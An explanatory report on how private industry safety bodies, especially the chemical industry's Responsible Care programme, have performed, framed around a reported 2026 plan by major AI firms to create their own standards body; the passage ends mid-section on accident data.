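# Track record of industry standard-setting bodies for dangerous technologies

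## What private safety bodies do and how to judge them

A standards body is an organization that writes safety rules for an industry, whether or not it also checks or enforces them. Some are government agencies, but many are private and are run and funded by engineers, insurers or firms in the industry. In the United States, private bodies have written safety rules for electrical goods since the 1890s and for steam boilers since the 1910s. Later ones covered nuclear reactors, chemical plants, power grids and offshore drilling. Self-regulation is narrower and means that firms in an industry jointly set and police rules for their own conduct. An insurers' laboratory that tests lamps is a standards body, but the lamp makers who send it their products are not regulating themselves.

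In September 2026, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). All three companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are basing the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokerage firms. Other industries have set up similar bodies for more than a century, with very mixed results, and their record can help in judging whether this one would make AI safer.

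### Five jobs

A private safety body may write rules, test or inspect, certify, share incident reports, and punish violations. It can do one of these jobs well while another goes undone.

A rule can fix a result, such as the pressure that a boiler must withstand, or a management practice, such as keeping a written plan for chemical spills. The choice matters when someone later tries to judge whether the rules worked. Responsible Care, the programme that the main US chemical trade association began in 1989, set management practices. Its codes contained more than 100 of these practices but no emission levels, and each company chose its own targets (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

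Someone then has to test the product or inspect the plant. This may be the firm itself, a competitor, or an outside auditor, whom the firm does not employ but may well pay. It also matters what they check. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) gives an example from US chemical distributors, which store chemicals and deliver them to users. An auditor of management systems could confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks. A group of 18 manufacturers wanted to know how the distributor's workers actually unloaded the trucks, so they paid for a separate inspection.

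Certification is a formal statement that a product or firm has been checked and meets a standard. It lets people who were not present at the check, such as buyers, insurers and building inspectors, learn the result. A check can also take place without certification. In the early Responsible Care reviews, as Nash described them, the company owned the report and its managers decided who could read it.

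Incident reports help firms find faults that have already caused failures elsewhere, since a valve that has failed at one plant may be about to fail at many others. Firms may report more candidly if the reports stay inside the group, but then outsiders have less evidence for judging the group.

Finally, punishment means imposing sanctions, such as a fine, a higher insurance premium, loss of a label, or expulsion, on a firm that breaks the rules.

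Few bodies do all five jobs.

| Body | What it does | What it lacks or leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters Laboratories (electrical and other products) | Writes rules, tests, certifies | Its main sanction is loss of its mark |
| American Society of Mechanical Engineers (boiler code) | Writes rules, authorizes makers to use its stamp | Insurers' and governments' inspectors examine boilers; state law supplies penalties |
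| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO (reactors) | Writes rules, inspects, shares incident reports | Issues no public safety certificate; legal penalties come from the federal regulator |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s (chemical plants) | Wrote rules | Members mostly checked themselves; the association expelled nobody |
| Center for Offshore Safety (drilling) | Writes guidance, certifies, collects incident data | Cannot fine an operator or stop a well |
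| North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC (power grids) | All five in some form | A federal agency approves its rules and reviews its penalties |
| FINRA (brokerage firms) | Writes rules, inspects, licenses brokers, punishes | Exchanging lessons from accidents is not its purpose |

The AI companies' plan includes some of the same functions. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) listed standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, along with the certification of outside auditors. Nobody had yet said how the body would punish violations.

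### From voluntary code to legal power

Private bodies also differ in the consequences for firms that ignore them. Voluntary codes are at the weak end. In the 1990s, the US textile makers' association let members choose whether to adopt its code, and Nash found that about a third did. Responsible Care was stricter because the chemical association made adoption a condition of membership, though a company that disliked the terms could still resign and go on making chemicals.

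In the middle of the scale, a firm needs a certificate because someone with money at stake demands one. In September 1999, Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to hold certificates under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. No law required this, but a supplier who refused would lose two very large customers. The chemical distributors felt similar pressure from the manufacturers who supplied them, who were asking about their practices. In response, the distributors' association set up a stricter programme than the manufacturers had, with compulsory outside audits. Underwriters Laboratories also owes much of its influence to insurers, retailers and local inspectors who look for its mark.

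Self-regulatory organizations are among the strongest of these bodies. They are private, but a statute or government agency authorizes them to make and enforce rules for their members. A firm that trades securities for the US public generally has to belong to one of them, FINRA, so resigning means leaving that business. NERC gained comparable authority over the power grid after decades as a voluntary body.

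INPO doesn't fit the scale well. No statute gives it authority over the companies that run reactors, but it has a government backstop, a public authority that can act if the private body fails or a firm defies it. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A body's own powers can therefore be a poor guide to how much pressure its members face.

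The founders of the planned AI body intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would therefore start as a largely voluntary body, even though its model, FINRA, has legal powers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argued from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. That argument concerns organizations with legal powers, and it applies more strongly to a body that has none.

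### Three tests of success

One test of a safety body is whether its members changed their conduct, for example by replacing a valve or delaying a launch. Signing a code or attending its workshops does not count. For many schemes, nobody can say whether members' conduct changed. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary environmental agreements. In 118 of them firms had no duty to report the results of their monitoring, and in 47 they had no duty to monitor anything. Evaluators who lack such data tend to rely instead on what Harrison called "soft" effects, such as better relations between business and government. These may be worth having, but Harrison thought it premature to assume that they lead to less pollution.

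The harm test is whether harm fell relative to a comparison group of similar firms or plants outside the scheme, whose record lets researchers estimate what would have happened without it. Harrison distinguished three baselines for judging a programme. The easiest is an earlier year. A harder one, which the harm test uses, is business as usual, meaning what firms would have done anyway in response to prices, customers and existing law. The hardest is the result that another policy, such as direct regulation, would have produced. A legislator choosing between a private body and a public regulator needs the hardest baseline, but hardly anyone has the data for it.

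One test of a safety body is whether its rules hold when they cost members money. Many safety measures pay for themselves, so adopting them doesn't show that a firm would follow a rule at its own expense. The chemical distributors' association ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review of their written policies, and of nine more some years later for refusing an on-site inspection. Over roughly the same period, the chemical manufacturers' association maintained that it had expelled no one, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure. The distributors' association did better on this test, but it kept the names of the departed companies secret, so customers could not easily act on the expulsions.

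A body can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its members may follow rules that address the wrong hazard, which changes their conduct without reducing harm. Harm may also fall for years under rules that no member has yet had a strong reason to break.

### Selection bias and comparison groups

If an industry's accident rate halves in the ten years after it founds a safety body, the body may not be the cause. Over the same period, equipment improves, old plants close, courts award damages and governments pass laws, and any of these could have produced the fall. In the US chemical industry, toxic emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly 50% in the years that King and Lenox studied, but members of Responsible Care improved no faster than chemical firms outside it.

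Comparing members with outsiders removes the influences that affect both. It brings in a new problem, selection bias, because firms choose whether to join and the ones that join may have been different all along. In symbols that need no more than addition:

*observed gap between members and outsiders = effect of the scheme + gap that would have existed without it*

Researchers observe only the left side of the equation. The last term is the selection bias, which can be positive or negative. If careful firms join because membership costs them little, the scheme looks better than it is. Harrison expected this to be the usual case for voluntary programmes that offer no subsidy. A lenient scheme may instead suffer from adverse selection, attracting the worst performers because they gain most from its good name. King and Lenox found that the companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others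 in their sectors, so a plain comparison of emissions would have made the programme look harmful even if it had no effect.

One remedy is to compare changes rather than levels. Suppose members' accident rate falls from 10 to 6 per thousand workers, while outsiders' falls from 8 to 5. Members improved by 4 and outsiders by 3, so the scheme's estimated effect is a reduction of 1 accident per thousand workers. This estimate is sound only if members would have followed the same trend as outsiders without the scheme, and they might not have. A plant that has a freak accident one year will probably have a better record the next, whatever its managers do. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes a scheme that recruits firms after a bad year look more effective than it is. The scheme may also affect outsiders. If it draws public attention to firms that stayed out, they may improve their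 safety in response, and the comparison will then understate what the scheme achieved.

Even a good comparison group can mislead if a study doesn't account for other differences between the groups. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes a study by the economist Michael Greenstone of sulfur dioxide in American air. Under the Clean Air Act, counties that missed the federal air standard faced stricter rules than counties that met it, and their sulfur dioxide levels fell faster. Once Greenstone accounted for other differences between the counties, he could attribute only a small part of the fall to the rules, and that part was generally not statistically significant. His study concerned a law rather than a private code, but evaluations of both need this kind of adjustment.

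A safety body's effect on rare disasters is even harder to judge. If an industry suffers one catastrophe every 25 years on average, with the same risk each year, the chance of a decade without one is *e*<sup>−10/25</sup>, or about 67%. A new safety body that halved the risk would raise that chance to about 82%. Because a decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, it is only weak evidence that the body reduced the risk. Researchers therefore often study smaller, more frequent events such as emissions, minor injuries or unplanned shutdowns, hoping that these rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe, though they may not.

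### What different kinds of evidence can support

The chemical industry offers the best conditions for a statistical comparison. The US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly emission reports from individual plants since 1987, and only about 130 of some 1,500 chemical firms belonged to the Responsible Care programme in 1990, so there were many non-members to compare with members. Researchers could therefore estimate the programme's effect on emissions with some confidence, but not its effect on rare explosions.

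Every US reactor operator belongs to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. A case study that draws on interviews and follows how inspectors and managers deal with each other can still explain how pressure reaches a badly run plant, but it can't measure how much safer the plant became. Reactor performance data can show that safety improved after INPO began its work, but not how much of the improvement came from INPO. The historical record on boilers and electrical goods has the same weakness, because metallurgy and design were advancing while the codes spread. Before-and-after comparisons of NERC and FINRA have it too, although the body at least stays roughly the same while its legal powers change.

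Accident investigators can often compel testimony and obtain documents that a company would never publish, and they can establish in detail which check failed and why. But inquiries are opened only after accidents, so an inquiry can show that a safety arrangement could fail but not how often it does. The evidence on frontier AI companies is the most limited, consisting of a few years of promises that observers can compare with the companies' conduct.

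Bitcoin mining pools belong in the comparison as a case of voluntary restraint, although they are not standards bodies and do none of the five jobs. A pool is a group of computer owners who combine their machines to earn newly issued bitcoins and share the proceeds. A pool with more than half of the network's computing power could reverse its own recent payments and block other people's, which would damage confidence in the currency that every pool depends on for income. Competing pools therefore share an interest in staying below that threshold, but each has a financial reason to keep growing, and there is no authority to stop them. Their conduct is unusually easy to check because Bitcoin's ledger is public and anyone can estimate a pool's share from the blocks it has produced, but the ledger doesn't show why an operator held back.

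## Theory: why competitors would police one another

In many industries, as in mining pools, every firm depends on something that any one firm can damage. The ecologist Garrett Hardin named this problem the tragedy of the commons in 1968. A fisherman who takes an extra boatload from a shared fishery keeps the whole catch, but everyone who fishes there shares the loss from a smaller stock, so each has a reason to keep taking more until few fish are left. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of fisheries, forests and underground water had written and enforced their own rules, though many scholars had long thought that only a government or private ownership could prevent overuse. Ostrom argued that these users succeeded where they could negotiate the rules, see whether others obeyed them and enforce compliance.

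Barnett and King (2008) argued in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that firms can share a commons even when, like chemical companies and reactor operators, they share no physical resource, because one firm's error can harm the others. They argued that the need to protect this commons can lead firms to set up a safety body.

### Shared reputation

An industry has a shared reputation when one firm's accident damages every firm in it. This happens largely because outsiders can't tell a careful firm from a careless one. Barnett and King gave the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, even those of firms that had sold nothing contaminated. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Investors marked down other chemical firms after the 1984 accident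 at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. INPO's founding chairman, recalling the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, called each operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

A careful firm could try to set itself apart from its competitors by publishing its own safety figures. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubted this would work. Outsiders have no comparable figures from the firm's competitors, and activists may single out the one firm whose figures they can examine. The careful firm therefore has to worry about how its competitors behave.

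If this account is right, safety bodies should appear mainly after disasters, when firms learn how much a competitor's accident can hurt them. They should also appear mainly in industries that the public distrusts. Nash found the second pattern among US trade associations, which had imposed environmental codes on their members only where citizens and officials saw the industry as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The pattern is weak evidence, though, because legislators are also most likely to regulate industries that the public distrusts, so firms may have been trying to prevent regulation.

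### A worked example

Suppose that an industry has ten firms. A safety measure would cost one of them $10m a year and cut its yearly risk of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that firm $500m and each of its nine rivals $200m. The expected yearly gains from the measure are:

*gain to the firm = 0.01 × $500m = $5m*

*gain to the industry = 0.01 × ($500m + 9 × $200m) = $23m*

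The firm would pay $10m to gain $5m, so it declines, although the industry as a whole would come out $13m ahead.

All ten firms would benefit from an agreement to adopt the measure. Each would pay $10m, gain $5m from its own lower risk and gain $18m from its rivals' lower risks. But a firm that broke the agreement while the others kept it would still gain the $18m and pay nothing, leaving it $5m better off than if it had complied. In this example, a firm has this incentive to free ride whatever the other firms do.

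Some firms can still gain from adopting the measure when others free ride. If only *k* firms adopt it, each gains $5m from its own lower risk and $2m from each of the others, which leaves (2*k* − 7) million dollars after the $10m cost. Three firms would each lose $1m, but four would each gain $1m, while the six outsiders would each gain $8m. Each of the four has a reason to stay, since the other three would lose money and give up if it left. In a group of five, a member could leave and expect the remaining four to carry on. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled firms facing the threat of a pollution tax and likewise found that a subgroup had an incentive to take part despite the free riders.

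Real firms also differ in how much they stand to lose. In the chemical industry, Lenox found that the leading participants in Responsible Care tended to be large companies that mainly made chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. The free riders tended to be small firms or firms that made few chemicals.

### Fines, detection and exit

To get the reluctant firm in the example to comply, a safety body has to make non-compliance cost it at least $5m a year. If *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a violation and *F* is the fine, the condition is:

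*p × F ≥ $5m*

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must be at least $20m. With a 5% chance, it must be at least $100m. Better inspection can therefore replace heavier fines, but someone has to pay the inspectors. The economists McEvoy and Stranlund compared a pollution tax with voluntary agreements whose members pay for enforcement. One condition they named as favouring an agreement is that its enforcer has much better monitoring or a heavier sanction than the government.

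Private bodies rarely have severe sanctions available. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes, but companies can't destroy a competitor's property. Lenox pointed out that US antitrust law also stops them from jointly boycotting a competitor or charging it more. Even fines may worry antitrust officials. A member of a voluntary scheme therefore has to agree to any punishment, and it can resign instead.

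A firm's ability to resign limits the sanctions a body can impose. Suppose membership is worth $12m to a firm, counting everything it would lose by leaving. The firm would resign rather than pay a fine above $12m. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is therefore at most $3m, which is less than the $5m the firm saves by ignoring the rule. To deter the firm, the body would have to raise the chance of detection to about 42% or make membership more valuable. Expulsion has the same limit, because it costs the firm exactly what membership was worth.

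Only benefits that end when a firm leaves count towards the value of membership. A firm that resigns still benefits from the industry's better reputation, so a body that offers nothing else has little to threaten its members with. A firm loses more by leaving if customers insist on the body's certificate, if regulators inspect former members more closely, or if the law makes membership compulsory, as with FINRA.

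A body with strong sanctions may still be reluctant to use them, because announcing that a member has broken the rules can damage the reputation all members share. *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight* (van Koten, 2015) notes that self-regulatory organizations have a mixed record in curbing market abuse, and that in theoretical models they have incentives to set lax standards or cover up violations. An earlier model by DeMarzo and colleagues, which van Koten discusses, suggests that government oversight can correct these incentives.

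### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Weak enforcement also encourages adverse selection. Outsiders tend to treat membership as a sign of care, and a company sued after an accident can cite the industry's code to argue that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compared this protection to insurance and expected it to be worth most to the firms with the worst records.

Suppose that lawsuits and protests cost a careful firm $2m a year and a careless one $8m, and that joining the standards body would halve those costs. If membership costs $2m a year, the careful firm stays out because it would save only $1m, while the careless firm joins because it would save $4m. An audit that required the careless firm to spend another $5m a year on repairs would remove its reason to join.

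Protection can also make a firm less careful once it has joined, which economists call moral hazard. In the ten-firm example, suppose that membership helps a firm in court, which cuts its own loss from an accident from $500m to $300m. The safety measure now saves it only $3m a year, so the expected penalty needed to make it comply rises from $5m to $7m. At a 25% chance of detection, that means a fine of $28m. A scheme that offers protection without checks could therefore leave an industry less safe than no scheme would.

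Lenox sorted firms into four groups. Leaders join and do the work, and laggards join without doing it. Free riders stay out and do nothing, while loners stay out but improve on their own, sometimes because joining a scheme full of laggards would hurt their reputation. Comparing the averages of members and outsiders can hide these differences, because laggards pull down the members' average and loners raise the outsiders'.

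### Norms and peer pressure

Other scholars think this reasoning relies too much on fines. Institutional theorists study how organizations adopt the habits and values of those around them. King and Lenox used this view to describe three ways a body without formal sanctions could still change its members' conduct. A chief executive may feel embarrassed when competitors discuss the company's poor record at a closed meeting. Managers who work under a code for years may come to share its values. Members can also copy good practices from each other. Gunningham, a scholar of regulation, included "industrial morality" in a defence of self-regulation and argued that economists had largely ignored its potential because they study individuals more than groups.

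If norms alone can change behavior, members should improve faster than outsiders even when the body never expels anyone. King and Lenox expected the effect to be strongest among the worst performers, who would face the most pressure and have the most to learn.

The main difficulty is cost. Copying can spread measures that pay for themselves, but no firm in the example would copy a measure that loses it $5m a year unless embarrassment or conviction mattered more to its managers than the money. That may be realistic in a small industry whose executives meet often and whose customers can't easily switch to a cheaper competitor, but it's less likely where competition is intense.

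### A club with a valuable label

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) treats voluntary environmental schemes as clubs. A club good, such as a golf course, is something that many people can enjoy at once but that its owner can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay. A scheme's label is a club good because many members can use it at once and non-members can't display it. In return for the label, members mainly have to meet the club's standards. A firm that leaves loses the label but still benefits from any improvement in the industry's reputation, so a more valuable label lets the club impose harsher sanctions before members would rather leave.

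Outsiders will value the label only if the standards are demanding and the club enforces them. Potoski and Prakash called the means of enforcement "swords" and listed outside audits, published results and sanctions. Strict standards discourage some firms from joining, but the club has a reason not to admit everyone, since a label that every firm holds doesn't show which ones are careful. A body that protects a shared reputation should instead try to recruit the whole industry, because one careless outsider can still hurt everybody.

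Members and their customers also have to trust whoever runs the club. Its sponsors could quietly weaken the standards once the label is well known, or tighten them after members have made investments they can't recover. Voting rules can make both harder. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, approves a new or changed standard only if two-thirds of the members that helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members support it.

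ISO 14001 provides some of the best evidence for the club account. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared the legal compliance of about 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Setting up the required management system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. After accounting for each facility's earlier compliance record and the possibility that better-run facilities had chosen to join, they concluded that certified facilities complied better than they would have without the scheme. They thought the label's reputation explained this but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of the cause.

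The account fits Responsible Care less well. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data to test whether chemical firms took part to gain a benefit reserved for participants or to sustain an institution that helped the whole industry. The evidence favoured the second explanation. If so, a member would have lost little by leaving, so the association could not have imposed heavy sanctions.

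### Heading off a law

Firms may also regulate themselves mainly to avoid stricter government regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. If they do, firms lobby too, and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from each side.

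Firms can avoid a new law by voluntarily doing less than it would require, because lobbying for the law is expensive for consumers. Suppose a law would be worth $100m to consumers and winning it would cost them $30m, for a net gain of $70m. If firms voluntarily make improvements worth $71m to consumers, consumers do better by not lobbying, and the firms avoid the rest of what the law would have required. The full model is more complicated, because voluntary improvements also change how hard each side would lobby.

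Firms don't always make such an offer. If consumers could never afford to organize, firms face no threat of a law and do nothing. If consumers can organize very cheaply, satisfying them in advance may cost firms more than fighting the law. Between these extremes, firms cut more pollution as organizing becomes cheaper. Every firm benefits when the others avert the law, so free riding arises here too. Firms that can coordinate, for instance through a trade association, can therefore avert the law in more situations.

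Maxwell and his co-authors tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated. US releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where a larger share of people belonged to two large conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after the economists allowed for pollution's possible effect on membership. This fits the model, but members of conservation groups can also sue or boycott a company, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a threatened law.

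In the model, voluntary cuts that avert a law leave both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works. Consumers must also know what the cuts are worth, and firms must be unable to reverse them, as when a filter is built into a factory rather than promised by a company that can change its mind. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation, which gives some reason to doubt that the public will reject weak offers. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

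### What each account predicts

More than one of these accounts can be true of the same body, but they make different predictions about who joins and when conduct improves, and different evidence would count against each.

| Account | Who should join | When conduct should improve | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation with free riding | Large, exposed firms, and poor performers if checks are weak | When the body detects and punishes violations | Members make costly improvements under a body that can't punish |
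| Norms and peer pressure | Firms whose managers meet often | Even without sanctions, especially among poor performers | Members improve no faster than outsiders after years of meetings |
| Club | Firms whose customers or regulators reward the label | When audits support a label that outsiders value | Firms bear high costs for a label that nobody rewards |
| Heading off a law | Enough of the industry to satisfy the public | When the threat of a law grows | Costly effort continues after the threat has gone |

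A government backstop complicates these tests, and INPO is the standard example. Members may obey the rules because they fear the regulator, the loss of their competitors' respect, or both.

### Irreversible accidents and outside victims

The calculations for the ten firms left out harm to people outside the industry. Suppose an accident would also do these people $20bn of harm, which they could not recover from the firms. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth another $200m a year to them. If the safety measure cost $50m instead of $10m, the ten firms would still reject it, because together they would gain only $23m. A safety body that perfectly served its members' common interest would reject it too. Such a body can stop firms from harming each other, but it has no reason to protect outsiders more than is profitable for the industry.

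King and Lenox compared chemical companies with fishermen. Overfishing directly hurts the people who fish, but pollution hurts a chemical company only if it damages the industry's reputation. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing what people believe, without reducing pollution. Harm that nobody traces to the industry, such as a slow poisoning, may not damage its reputation.

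The incentive is even weaker for very large accidents, because a company generally can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $2bn loses the same $2bn whether its accident does $5bn of harm or $500bn. Its owners might be among the victims of a wide enough disaster, but they would still have little financial reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

Barnett and King described how a crisis often brings competitors together by showing them that they share a risk. An industry can't rely on this if its first crisis could be irreversible. It also can't learn which rules work from a series of accidents, and a fine after the accident would come too late. The standard-setting body would have to punish breaches that have not yet hurt anyone, based on risk estimates that members can easily dispute.

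King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, may need to administer the sanctions. These outsiders would have to be independent enough to judge fairly and know enough to investigate a firm. Where most of the victims are outside the industry, outsiders would also have to decide how much safety to require, because a level that suits the members will be too low for everyone else.

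## Statistical comparisons: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

For the first 15 years of Responsible Care, no outsiders were informed enough to punish members who ignored its codes. Economists have used plants' emission reports to estimate whether the programme reduced members' pollution, and workplace safety records to estimate whether it reduced their accidents.

### Origins and rules

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association started Responsible Care in 1985, soon after the Bhopal disaster. The programme's first code dealt with communication. In the Canadian wording that Barnett and King quote, plant managers had to "identify and respond to community concerns" and tell local people about the risks. The main US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

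Sulfuric acid producers founded the US association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. By the 1990s, its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Its immediate problem was public opinion. In polls that King and Lenox cite, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Apart from people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

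Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning and communication with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health and safety, distribution, and customers' use of products. King and Lenox pointed out that because the codes set no emission levels, a company could meet the call for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

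Enforcement was just as loose. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association said companies "move at the pace that's right for them", though it expected them to keep reporting progress. The association relied mainly on embarrassment. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe quarterly regional meetings where the heads of leading firms put pressure on those who had fallen behind.

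Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, concluded that collective action problems weakened the programme in Australia, since each firm could leave the effort to others. Chemical firms sell much of their output to each other, so large companies might counter this by putting pressure on their suppliers. Gunningham later described big firms doing so. Barnett and King cite this account but note that, apart from a few anecdotes, nobody has observed such sanctions.

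Activists tested whether US members were as open as the programme required. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a peer review, in which people from elsewhere in the industry examined a company's procedures but not its emissions or legal compliance. When the activists repeated their calls in 1998, only 25% of plants were willing and able to give them the information.

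### Comparing members with outsiders

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care members made up about a tenth of the firms, but they were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

The government's list of toxic chemicals ranges from phosgene, a chemical weapon, to food colouring, so adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading. King and Lenox instead used the size of spill that a company has to report as an emergency to weight each of 246 chemicals. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

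They also had to allow for what each plant made and how big it was. Making rayon, for example, is much dirtier than making industrial gases. For every narrow product category and every year, they estimated how emissions normally rose with the number of workers, and then scored each plant by its distance from that norm:

*relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and product*

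They standardized the scores to compare plants in different categories. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by production. Since the norm moves each year, a plant that cleaned up only as fast as similar plants would show no improvement on this measure.

Firms were more likely to belong if they were large, concentrated on chemicals or well known. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students whether they recognized a company or its brands.) Members also tended to be in dirtier lines of business and to pollute more than other firms in the same line. Most members were already in the association when the programme began, so this apparent adverse selection probably wasn't caused by dirty firms rushing to hide behind the programme. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data for *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89% of the observations on member plants were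 of plants whose owners had belonged before the programme began. King and Lenox also found little difference between existing members and the firms that joined or left later.

Between 1990 and 1996, Responsible Care members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. The statistically significant gap was 0.045 units a year, about a ninth of the typical variation in firms' yearly improvement. King and Lenox controlled for firms' starting emissions, which matters because dirtier firms tend to improve faster. These firms have more cheap improvements left to make, and their emissions also tend to move back toward the average through regression to the mean.

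The gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. This method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox considered the evidence that members did worse to be weak, but they were more confident that members had not done better.

They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. One interpretation they offered was that the programme had improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing activists' attention to firms that hadn't joined. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the law from those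 of the programme.

Careful record-keeping might explain part of the result. If members had measured their emissions more thoroughly than non-members in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy improvements left. A study of 16 plants by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox, may also help explain why meetings and shared advice achieved so little. It found that the programme had most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme of their own, rather than on those with the most to learn.

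### Accounting for the choice to join

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought selection bias could have distorted King and Lenox's results in either direction, since firms might have joined Responsible Care because they were struggling to cut pollution or because they were going to cut it anyway.

They also distrusted some of the data. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the ratio of one year's production to the previous year's, which plants reported to the government. Plants had no agreed way of calculating this ratio, so one whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

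To deal with selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that a company joins as a whole, while its plants pollute separately. Suppose officials in New Jersey make Dow clean up a plant there. Dow then has less left to do to meet the programme's pollution code, so it is more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although the New Jersey officials have no power over its emissions. Economists call a factor like the New Jersey rules an instrument, because it affects who joins without directly affecting the outcome they want to study.

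A simple example shows how this gives an estimate. Suppose that 60% of plants are members if their owner's other plants face strict rules, compared with 40% of the rest. Suppose also that the plants with strictly regulated sisters pollute 2% more on average. If the rules affect them only through membership, then:

*effect of membership = difference in pollution ÷ difference in membership = 2% ÷ 0.20 = 10%*

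The study's instruments included how much of the pollution from a firm's other plants fell under strict federal technology rules, what those plants made, and what their neighbourhoods were like. Single-plant firms needed different instruments, such as whether they had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

In an early version, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had no statistically significant effect on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction in air pollution per worker to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset roughly four years of progress. The size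 of the increase is uncertain because the estimate changed so much between versions, but neither version supports the idea that the programme substantially reduced pollution.

The method would fail if plants with the same owner affected each other's pollution directly. For example, Dow might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and then use it in Louisiana. But this would lower pollution at plants whose owners were more likely to join, making the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain why members seemed to pollute more. The instruments for single-plant firms are easier to doubt, because firms that joined a trade association years earlier may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution.

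Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could only suggest why membership might increase pollution. Regulators may have watched members less closely, or managers may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting emissions. They also cite Givel, who used confidential industry documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to avoid regulation. In the early version of their paper, the programme's effect was more favourable at plants that had initially polluted more, but only about 1% of member plants had a statistically significant reduction.

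### Fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to the federal workplace safety agency. Member plants had more of these accidents than non-member plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But member plants were also larger and in more polluting lines of business, so they might have been expected to have more.

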